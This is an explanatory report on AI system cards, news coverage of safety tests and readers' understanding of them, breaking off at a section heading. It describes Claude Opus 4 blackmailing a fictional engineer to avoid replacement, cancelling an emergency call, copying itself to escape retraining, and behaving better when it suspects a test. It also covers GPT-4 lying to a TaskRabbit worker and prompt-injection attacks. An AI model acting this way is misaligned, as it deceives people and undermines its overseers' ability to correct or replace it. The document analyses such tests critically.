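Some people who worry about AI catastrophes argued in 2026 that outsiders should routinely scrutinise system cards, because they expected the cards to get worse. They predicted that companies would let AI write more of each card, and that the most dangerous period might be when the drafts were good enough that staff stopped checking them properly. They thought companies might also run more of their tests on early versions of a model. They expected the cards to become harder to check as models arrived faster and companies kept more of their research secret.

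The auditors worry most that, as models become more dangerous, a company would be tempted to mislead governments, the public and even its own staff by playing down the risks. An honest card might prompt a government to intervene, and a company in a close race would have more to lose from a delay.

They accept that some pressures work in the other direction, but they don't expect these to be enough. AI could run more experiments and read more transcripts than people can, and governments and rivals will have more reason to look closely.

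The evidence so far is mixed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Average scores fell as the commercial stakes rose, which supports the prediction. But the companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, so the drop doesn't show that their safety reporting got worse, and the higher stakes may not have caused the drop.

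Companies do test early versions of their models. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says it ran several of its biological and chemical weapons tests on an earlier version that lacked the usual safety training. It expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare the two directly. The practice goes back to at least 2023, when the outside testers who checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself never had the final model.

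A later Anthropic card is some evidence against the prediction. In September, Anthropic put its higher risk rating near the front of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which a company trying to hide bad news probably wouldn't have done. But Anthropic had already disclosed the cybersecurity incidents behind the rating, so it could hardly have ignored them.

Outside scrutiny is useful even if system cards don't get worse. Outsiders can already check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, whether a model might have done well because it knew it was being tested, and whether the people who made a test agree with how the company interprets the results. Employees may sincerely believe a weak argument that their own model is safe, and a good critic could change their minds while there is still time to act on it.

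But critics have to be quick. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard in two days, whereas a systematic comparison of several long cards takes much longer. Fable 5's successor came out less than three months after Fable 5.

### Does criticism punish the more open company?

The people who predict worse cards also worry that the scrutiny they recommend could lead companies to disclose less. They argue that a poor card is better than none, and that nobody should treat a company more harshly for publishing a poor card than for publishing nothing.

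The hidden safeguard shows why this is a serious concern. Anthropic designed it so that users wouldn't notice it, and it affected about three requests in 10,000. If the company had left it out of the card, outsiders might have taken months to find it, or might never have found it. Anthropic disclosed it and got headlines about sabotage, which a rival doing the same thing in secret would have avoided.

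Most of the critics, however, rightly objected to the secrecy towards users. Anthropic could have learned that it shouldn't secretly weaken answers, or that it shouldn't disclose doing so. Outsiders can't tell which lesson it learned. The risk rating in the September card is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic was still publishing unflattering judgments about its models after the June outcry.

Simula's audit is a good model for criticism that doesn't punish openness. It compared Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, identified the problems the companies share, and credited Anthropic where it had disclosed more. A journalist who reported only the hidden safeguard and the safety declines would make Anthropic seem unusually bad. However, companies that don't publish a system card escape this kind of audit.

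Whether a poor card is better than none depends on what is wrong with it. Without the Fable 5 card, outsiders would not have known that the model handled long conversations about self-harm worse through the API than in Anthropic's app. Developers can use that information even if the summary made the problem sound more settled than it was. A card with reassuring conclusions and no results would give experts nothing to check, and might lead other readers to trust a model they would otherwise have been careful with.

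The best way to protect the more open companies is to ask the others the same questions. Critics of the hidden safeguard could have asked OpenAI and Google whether they ever weaken answers without telling the user, and reported any refusal to answer as prominently as Anthropic's admission.

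## How test results in system cards became headlines

Most people who hear about a system card probably do so from a journalist, usually because one test result made a good story. In May 2025, journalists reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Willison, a specialist reviewer, counted this among the card's "most entertaining details" in *Agentic Misalignment* and was not surprised by the media attention.

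### What Anthropic wrote about the test

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. The blackmail test takes up three paragraphs on page 27. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, to tell Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

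The best-known figure, 84%, comes from one version of the test, in which the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. Anthropic writes that Opus 4 used blackmail more often when the new system seemed to have different values, and that earlier models also did it in "a noticeable fraction" of runs. It gives no figures for either claim and doesn't state how many runs the 84% is based on.

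Anthropic designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

Four pages earlier, Anthropic describes extreme actions like this as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% is the rate of blackmail in a situation that Anthropic built to provoke it, while "rare" refers to how hard it was to find such situations. The 84% therefore doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

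Anthropic concluded that its concerns about Opus 4 did not amount to "a major new risk". It added that the model was more capable than earlier ones and that people would probably give it more power, which might increase the risk somewhat.

### What the news stories kept

Six of the seven stories compared here appeared soon after the release. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, does not mention testing, but the first sentence does. Further down, the BBC explains that the company was fictional and that the model had only two choices. It also quotes the phrase "rare and difficult to elicit" and links to the card.

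Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) doesn't mention the test until the middle of the story, and it leaves out the forced choice. It says the model "did start with less drastic efforts", which makes it sound as though Opus 4 tried persuasion before turning to blackmail. Anthropic had written that the model generally preferred persuasion, but that this scenario ruled persuasion out.

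Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* begins by claiming that the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use" that ability. The rest of the article is one of the most complete accounts of the test, and includes the 84% blackmail rate, the detail about shared values and the forced choice. But it makes a significant error when it attributes Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4 to the model's "concerning behavior". Anthropic had adopted them mainly because of the risk that the model could help someone make biological or similar weapons, as Axios explained.

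HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) mentions testing in its first sentence and the forced choice later. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) has the most accurate headline of the group, but its three short paragraphs omit the forced choice. Fortune (2025) says in the summary above its article that the test was fictional, and later calls it "highly contrived".

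The seventh story came from the news agency AFP five weeks after the release. In *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, Urbain (2025) writes that "under threat of being unplugged" Claude 4 "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Fortune added "during stress-testing scenarios" to the headline, and Urbain mentions much later in the article that such behaviour appears only in extreme tests. But he never tells readers that the engineer and the affair were invented.

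| Outlet | Where readers first learn of a test | Invented company or emails? | Only two options? | 84%? | "Rare"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Headline | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fortune | Summary above the article | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BBC | First sentence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| HuffPost | First sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fox Business | Subheading, which calls the affair "fabricated" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
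| Axios | Middle of the story | Yes | No | No | No |
| Urbain (AFP) | Headline, as Fortune ran it | No | No | No | No |

Six of the seven articles told readers that the company or the emails were invented, and four explained the forced choice, so the articles are better than critics of AI hype tend to think. The headlines are worse, since four could describe something that happened in a real office. There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of how the press reports AI safety tests. These seven stories are a small, hand-picked sample, so they show which details tend to be left out but not how often.

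The Entrepreneur headline *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) went further, turning the result into a prediction about the reader. The line below it does mention the choice between blackmail and deactivation. But the engineer in the test was replacing an AI agent that could read and send emails and had found a damaging secret about the engineer. Someone who closes a chat window is not in that position. PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and then told readers that the figure "requires context".

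### What else was in the card

Anthropic was more worried by another finding than by the blackmail. It wrote that "many of our most concerning findings" involved early versions of the model that were too willing to follow harmful instructions, for example by planning terrorist attacks. The company had accidentally left a dataset out of training and believed that restoring it, along with other changes, had largely fixed the problem. Fortune mentioned the problem in the summary above its article, right after the blackmail. HuffPost reported it much further down its article.

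None of the seven stories mentioned prompt injection, which was probably a more immediate problem for anyone who wanted the model to handle email. Anthropic tested Opus 4 in about 600 scenarios in which hidden text or pop-ups tried to hijack the model while it was operating a computer. With safeguards, it resisted 89% of the attacks. Without them, it resisted 71%, slightly fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. These percentages make a less dramatic story than the scenario involving the engineer.

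Journalists also reported information that wasn't in the card. Axios questioned Anthropic's executives at the company's developer conference. Jan Leike, who leads its safety work, said that the company had "ended up in a really good spot" but that such behaviour showed why thorough testing was necessary. The BBC quoted a post by Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saying that the company saw blackmail "across all frontier models". Lynch's claim made Anthropic look less unusual, and the company published the evidence for it a month later.

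### How much the number depends on the conditions

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described the research in full and noted the "widespread attention" the blackmail had received. It begins by stating that the people and companies are fictional and that the experiments harmed nobody. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, usually running each one 100 times. The model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversees a company's email, and the man with the secret was now an executive called Kyle Johnson.

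Anthropic's researchers ruled out the other options one at a time by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Because they didn't do the same for the other models, the rates are a poor basis for ranking companies.

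The results for Opus 4 vary enormously with the set-up.

| What the test involved | Runs in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and a goal that conflicts with the company's plans | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither a threat nor a conflict | 0% |
| Threat of replacement, and the model states that the situation is real | 55.1% |
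| Threat of replacement, and the model states that it is in a test | 6.5% |

The third row is the closest match for the card's 84%, because in both cases the new system shared the model's goals. The fourth row is more relevant to most users. When the models faced no threat and no conflict of goals, none of the 16 blackmailed Kyle, even though the emails still mentioned the affair.

The last two rows come from an experiment in which Anthropic asked the model to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 107 of 500 runs, Opus 4 stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Kyle in about 59 of those. In 324 runs it stated that the situation was a test, and it blackmailed him in about 21 of those.

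The model usually suspected it was being tested, which readers could take as evidence that the coverage was alarmist. But it behaved better when it suspected a test, so artificial tests might make models look safer than they are. Anthropic couldn't settle the question, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the real causes of its behavior.

Anthropic also acknowledged that putting the affair and the replacement so close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses a detail because the story seems to call for it. It knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. None of the seven news stories had given readers any advice, but Anthropic recommended that people require human approval for any irreversible action, limit the information an agent can see, and be careful about telling an agent to pursue a goal strongly.

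Some of the later coverage was more careful. Fortune (2025) called the original test a "highly engineered experiment" in its report on the June study. LawAI, which writes for a legal and policy audience, chose the title "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" but put "in recent simulations" in the subheading. The title refers to a test in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel an emergency call. Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would, or should, set up a model that way.

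### What later cards reported

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, has sections on blackmail and evaluation awareness, which turned out to be connected. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found that reading the blackmail emails activated the model's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

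This time, Fortune (2025) led with the caveat that the model often recognizes when someone is testing it, and that this could affect its safety. This warning applies to nearly every result in a modern system card, so it is more useful to readers than another anecdote about blackmail.

Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail tests in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is quoted on Willison's blog. The model's responses had often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company wrote that it did not trust the results "to be representative" of behaviour in real extreme situations.

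In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic now thinks the main cause of earlier models' blackmail was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which didn't prepare the model to work as an agent with tools such as email.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the blackmail test helped surprisingly little, cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained its values cut misbehaviour to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement, with much less data, from conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Because these conversations look nothing like the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

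News coverage seems to drop the caveats from good test results as easily as from bad ones. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Anthropic says it has eliminated blackmail from its production models. That claim goes further than a perfect score on one evaluation, and the run of perfect scores starts with Haiku 4.5, whose system card had warned against trusting the results. Sonnet 4.5 had also scored close to zero on blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Anthropic accepts that its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude.

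### The CAPTCHA story

The same thing had happened two years earlier with GPT-4, but the card itself left out the conditions. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, also gave it a task involving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. In Cox's March 2023 report for Vice, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker jokingly asks whether it is a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should hide that it is one and make up an excuse, then replies that it has a vision impairment. The worker provides the CAPTCHA results.

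Boing Boing (2023) reproduced the steps, including the phrase "when prompted to reason out loud", one of the few signs in the published account that people were guiding the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later told the story on the television programmes Morning Joe and The Daily Show and in the New York Times. In his Morning Joe version, GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it found a website where it could hire a person. He took this as evidence that AI can already "manipulate people".

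Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared this account with the testers' transcripts. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a person, told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf and, when it lost track of the task, reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. Harari's version was nearly identical to OpenAI's, which had left out the prompts and the human help.

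A six-page record of the test contained the missing details. The essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* describes finding it through a link in another of the center's reports, and includes a guess that very few people have read it. Even Quanta Magazine got parts of the story wrong. Four days after publication, it corrected its description of how the testers had guided the model, and the article still credits some of the center's work to OpenAI's researchers.

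The anecdote is less impressive with the prompts restored, but nobody told GPT-4 to claim that it had poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine explains the excuse as something "Mary Brown" was statistically likely to write, since many people with impaired vision complain about CAPTCHAs online. That may be true, but the worker was a real person who believed a lie. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* lists him or her as the party harmed. The same database includes HuffPost's article about the blackmail test, in which the engineer was fictional.

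Most retellings also left out what the test was for, and that the center had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself without human help.

### Was the coverage worth having?

The blackmail case is weak evidence for Quanta Magazine's suspicion that companies volunteer frightening stories because these are excellent advertising. Anthropic put the result on page 27, played down the risk and later worked to remove the behaviour. Still, a company may well benefit from seeming to have built something powerful.

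The magazine's other objection is that models in these tests act as they do because people tell them to. It examined a talk in which Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts from Apollo Research show that testers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton told Quanta Magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 card. The closest passage in the card describes "a few instances" in which Opus 4 took fictional opportunities to copy itself, generally when it was about to undergo extremely harmful retraining.

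The objection is sound for the Apollo test but weaker for blackmail. In Anthropic's June study, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs even when nobody had given it a goal. That result doesn't prove Hinton's claim that such systems "want to survive like we do", because Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

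Contrived tests can still be worth reporting because testers want to find a dangerous tendency before someone gives an agent control of a real company's email. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends such tests, but it also claims that models from all the providers misbehaved at "remarkably similar rates". In the main blackmail experiment, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 96%, so even sympathetic experts leave out details.

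The coverage of Opus 4 was probably better than none. It told people who would never open a system card that AI agents can behave badly under pressure, which is true and worth knowing. Most of the harm comes from versions of the story that circulate without the article. At Davos in January 2026, Harari told political and business leaders that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive".

Companies could make this less likely. The Opus 4 card gives the 84% in one paragraph and the forced choice in the next, so anyone who copies only the sentence with the number omits the most important condition. Anthropic could have put both in one sentence: "In a fictional scenario that left it no other way to avoid replacement, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs."

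## Experiments with non-expert readers

Summaries and news stories tend to omit the conditions behind a result, so it seems sensible for companies themselves to write a shorter, clearer document for the public. Very few researchers have tested whether this works by giving such a document to members of the public. The best experiment so far used invented supermarket systems rather than chatbots.

### A short card against a full report

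An impact assessment is a report on how an AI system might benefit or harm people and what its operator will do about the risks. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, working at Nokia Bell Labs, tried to fit one onto a card that anybody could use.

They began with three focus groups of four people. Five of the 12 participants were AI developers, three were compliance experts and four were neither. The participants expected to use a card when deciding, often in a hurry, whether to buy a service, or when something had gone wrong and they needed to know whom to contact. One wanted it to "tell right away how safe the product is and who certified it". A developer suggested that online services such as ChatGPT show the card just before a new user finishes signing up.

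The top of the finished card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under EU law. Below that, the card lists the benefits, then each risk next to the steps the operator is taking to reduce it. It ends with contact details for complaints. The phrases are short, and the researchers estimate the reading level at about age 16 to 17.

They then tested the card online with 235 people in the United States. Of these, 65 were AI developers, 65 were compliance experts and 105 were members of the public whose age, sex and race roughly matched the national population. The two invented systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads licence plates. Each participant used the card for one system and a longer report on the same topics for the other.

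After reading each document, the participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Members of the public wrote to the people who had installed the system, either asking them to remove it or thanking them for it, and gave their reasons. The developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee.

Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They looked at whether the email dealt with the system's actual use, made a clear recommendation, discussed risks, suggested ways to reduce them and was easy to follow.

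This is a harder test than asking people what they remember. Someone can remember that the checkout is "high risk" without knowing what might go wrong. To write a good email, they have to decide which facts matter, take a side and explain why. This is close to acting on the information, the last of the four tests of disclosure.

The researchers' example of a very poor email says the new system will improve people's familiarity with AI but makes no recommendation. Their best example rejects the face-recognition checkout because security updates are not enough to protect such sensitive data, and argues that "you must judge the system by what happens when it fails".

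| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |

With the card, members of the public scored about one point higher, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a change of format. They also finished about a sixth faster and made 2.34 arguments per email, up from 1.57. On the researchers' scale, an email scoring 2 mentions at least one risk but makes a weak or unclear recommendation. An email scoring 3 takes a clear position and discusses at least two risks and two ways to reduce them. The card raised the typical member of the public's score from just below 2 to just below 3.

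Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails, on average, than experts who had the report. But the experts gained more from the card, so the gap between developers and the public grew from 0.26 points to 0.61. A clearer document seems to help everyone but not to make up for a lack of background knowledge.

The public also found the card easier to use than the report, giving it 63 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and the report 49. A score of 68 is usually considered average. Three in ten preferred the report. People who recommended rejecting a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who supported the system, perhaps because critics need more detail to make their case. One developer liked the card's simplicity less than most and worried that there was "something missing in the big picture".

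The study has some weaknesses. The people who scored the emails had helped create the card, and although they didn't know which document a writer had used, the wording may sometimes have given it away. Emails score higher if they mention risks together with ways to reduce them, and the card sets these out side by side, so some of the improvement may come from copying a neater list. The scale also has no separate check on whether the writer understood the facts, so a confident mistake might still earn a good score.

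### Why a system card is a harder case

Members of the public spent about six and a half minutes reading the report and writing the email. At 240 words a minute, they could have read about 1,600 words in that time if they had written nothing. The average system card in Free Systems' collection is almost 20 times that length. Either the report was fairly short or people skimmed it, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone is given 30,000 words to read.

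Shortening a system card would also lose much more. The researchers' card covered the same topics as their report, so participants who used the card missed mostly detail. A one-page version of the GPT-5.6 card would have to leave out nearly everything. OpenAI would choose what to keep, and unlike the researchers, who wrote both of their documents, it has a product to sell. Judging by the GPT-5.6 card's six opening points, a shorter version could be very readable and still omit what most users need.

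The risks of a supermarket checkout are also easier to picture than those of a general-purpose chatbot. A shopper can imagine thieves stealing a database of faces, and can ask the supermarket to remove the system or shop somewhere else. A chatbot has thousands of uses with different risks, and a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is harder to interpret.

For these reasons, the study is good evidence that format matters, but weak evidence that a short system card would work equally well. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards should replace detailed reports, particularly when a company must prove it has followed the rules.

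### Earlier tests of model cards

In a 2023 study of non-experts, which Bogucka and colleagues summarise, Bracamonte and colleagues compared shorter and longer model cards. Readers considered the longer ones less understandable, but the short one made them trust the AI slightly less. These are readers' opinions, and people can feel that they have understood something when they haven't. Still, the result suggests an awkward choice for a company that wants people to trust its model, because a longer card might increase trust but be harder to understand.

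Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues studied readers' understanding more directly in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). They interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it, statistics or computer science. Each analyst read an ordinary model card for a program that judges whether text is positive or negative, and said what they were thinking as they went.

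Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but couldn't say what its answers would look like, and one mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident. The researchers had expected some difficulty, but not this much. The analysts were better prepared than the general public, since the researchers had turned away 89 applicants who said they had never used machine learning or language models. The model was also far simpler than GPT-5.6.

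The analysts then saw an interactive version, which stated the model's purpose prominently, explained the technical terms and let them test the model on their own sentences. They could also record that they disagreed with its answer. Eighteen of the 20 found this version easier to read and understand. However, they always saw it after a demonstration and after spending time on the ordinary card, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Several said that clearer wording and layout would have helped even without the interactive parts.

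Safety and ethics were the hardest topics in both versions. The card listed unintended uses, but one analyst asked how anyone would know what counted as unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical fault in the model's training, not as discrimination against people. Only four thought the interactive card's examples about sensitive groups could prompt a useful discussion, and two worried that more safety guidance would give people a false sense of security.

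Readers also had little patience. One analyst said they would give up after 30 to 40 seconds if the information was hard to find. Hardly anyone that impatient would get from the summary of the GPT-5.6 card to the story about the deleted virtual machines on page 19, even if they would have understood it.

### How rarely anyone tests the format on readers

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation, reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI. They counted only eight proposals that included evidence from people using the format, though their list of publications seems to show seven. For 26 others, including Mitchell and colleagues' original model card, the only evaluation was that somebody had filled in the format.

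The remaining proposals had no evaluation. They appear to include the framework by Chmielinski and colleagues, which calls for legible AI documentation, so nobody had yet checked whether following its advice made documents easier to read.

Winecoff and Bogen also found 14 studies of existing formats. They sorted these and the tests of new formats into studies of practitioners and studies of published documents, with no category for the general public. Most participants built AI systems or used them at work, but the non-technical ones still often struggled with simplified technical details, such as measures of accuracy.

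Winecoff and Bogen's review concentrates on how documentation helps organisations manage AI, so they had less reason to look for experiments with the public. They picked studies for relevance instead of searching systematically, and their list doesn't include Bracamonte and colleagues' study. The review therefore can't prove that no one has tested a format on ordinary readers, but it does show that people who design AI documentation usually don't test whether anyone understands it. By contrast, researchers have tested drug and privacy disclosures on large numbers of consumers.

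### Recent experiments with labels and scores

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in 2025 or 2026 that measured what members of the public understood after reading a frontier model's system card, or a safety score from one. The closest studies are about other kinds of information.

Some researchers have proposed AI labels like those on fridges and washing machines. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people about prototype labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). Most worked with AI, and only one was a beginner. The interviewees liked being able to take in the information quickly but felt the labels lacked detail.

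The two labels they saw show how a single grade can mislead. Both were for image-recognition programs. The one graded A was right 63% of the time, and the one graded C was right 81% of the time. The grade combined accuracy with other measures, and the A program used much less energy and ran faster. Someone who took A to mean "more reliable" would choose the program that makes about twice as many mistakes. A safety grade that combined, say, refusals of dangerous requests with resistance to prompt injection could mislead people in the same way.

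A label can also change readers' opinion of an article without giving them much information about it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. When the article carried a label stating that AI had produced it, readers thought it was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for the policy didn't change. The label identified AI as the writer but didn't indicate whether any particular statement was wrong.

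Patients seem to want more than a label. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes showing 18 people prototype labels for AI tools in heart medicine. The participants wanted more detailed information and signs that someone else had vouched for the tool, such as its regulatory status. This matches the focus group member's wish to know who had certified a product. In the GPT-5.6 card, the closest equivalent is the work of outside testers.

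Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, writing about health AI in *npj Digital Medicine*, recommend that labels link to more detailed information and that designers improve the labels by testing them on users. Another recent study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), concerns how lay users' trust changes when they learn about a model's limitations. Trust is worth measuring, but a reader could trust a model less after reading its card and still not know which of its answers to double-check.

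The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group the opening summary of a system card, a second group a plain-language version and a third the full document. They could then ask readers what a "High" rating means, or whether they would let the model work on their files unsupervised. Bogucka and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour. At that rate, paying 235 people for half an hour each would cost around $1,400, which OpenAI could easily afford.

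### What changes in a plain-language version

Brooks, Huang and Mace propose a separate card for politicians and officials in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy forum. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to draw up a template covering matters such as a model's purpose, training data, known risks and likely effects on society. As an example, they rewrite part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download.

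Meta's text calls Llama an "auto-regressive language model" with an "optimized transformer architecture". Brooks and colleagues instead explain how the model learns relationships between words and uses them to predict the next ones. They also change "pretrained" to "trained on data downloaded from the internet". An official who had never read about machine learning would probably find the new text much easier to understand.

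The rewrite is also longer, at about 120 words to Meta's 75, and less specific. It omits two of Meta's figures, the roughly 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) used to train the model and the more than 25 million computer-generated examples used to refine it. It also omits Meta's reason for refining the model, which was to make it more helpful and safer. It adds that humans did not monitor the basic training by hand, which is not in the passage that Brooks and colleagues quote.

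The new version leaves out the numbers, which may not matter much, since few officials know whether 15 trillion tokens is a lot. It also leaves out the purpose of the extra training, which matters more. It mostly explains how language models work and doesn't cover what this one might do wrong, though the original passage from Meta's card wasn't about risks either. Brooks and colleagues present the new text as easier to understand but don't report testing it on any officials.

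Brooks and colleagues also give an example in which simpler words would not have helped. A widely downloaded image model came with a warning that its training data might lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". They say the card didn't mention that a 2023 study had found child sexual abuse material in the data.

### One GPT-5.6 result in plain words

The virology troubleshooting result in the GPT-5.6 card shows how much a rewrite has to add. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 55.5%, above an expert threshold of 31%. A version for someone with no background in AI or biology might read:

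> Laboratory experiments with viruses often go wrong. We asked Sol 350 difficult questions about such problems, and it got about 56% right, while 36 virologists got about 22% right. Sol can therefore give good written advice on these problems, often better than a specialist's. We have not tested whether a person with little training could follow that advice in a real laboratory. As a precaution, we assume Sol could help such a person make a known biological weapon. We use filters to block dangerous requests, but they don't catch everything.

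This is much clearer about what OpenAI tested and what it did as a result. It also separates answering questions from doing laboratory work, which a reader looking at a percentage could easily confuse. Giving both results as numbers out of 100 should help, since research cited by Bogucka and colleagues found that people less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%".

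But the rewrite changes the comparison. The card's 31% represents a particularly strong virologist, while the 22 in the rewrite is the average. Sol's score is 1.8 times the first figure and 2.5 times the second, so the rewrite makes the model look further ahead. Both comparisons are accurate, but most readers wouldn't know that the writer had chosen between them.

The rewrite also doesn't explain the all-or-nothing scoring, so the virologists seem oddly bad at their own subject. It omits OpenAI's warning that Sol may be more capable than its scores indicate, as well as the other three biology tests, including the one on which Sol fell short of the experts' threshold. Adding all this would make the text several times longer, and it already uses about 100 words for a single row of a table.

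Most readers still couldn't do much with the information, except perhaps support stricter rules or ask what the filters miss. They might also misunderstand it. A good test would be to ask people afterwards whether OpenAI had shown that an untrained person could make a virus with Sol's help. If many answered yes, the rewrite would have failed, even if they found it easy to read.

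## Missing cards and the laws that now require them

In spring and summer 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a card. No US law required one then, so critics could only point to promises the companies had made to governments.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model that was more powerful than the best models then available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, except for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

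### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, calling it the company's most intelligent model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, three weeks after the release, which critics called meagre, and a full technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promises. Google denied the accusation.

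OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April. It said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. This was a fair reading of the White House promise, since OpenAI already had stronger models. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the widely used GPT-4o, and developers using it had no report on what else had changed. In mid-May, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety scores, including GPT-4.1's results on harmful content, jailbreaks and invented facts.

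xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained about the missing card, and one called the release "reckless". An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. xAI's card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

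xAI has published some safety results since August 2025, but its 2025 cards were only a few pages long, and it did not begin writing long reports until August 2026. This may explain why sources disagree about when its documentation became substantial. Campsie and colleagues found nothing extensive before Grok 4.6, in August 2026, while *AI Transparency Atlas*, a 2025 survey, describes a card for Grok 4.1 that covers refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous capabilities and training.

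Google and OpenAI both relied on labels that they could define themselves, "experimental" and "not frontier."

### What the surveys count

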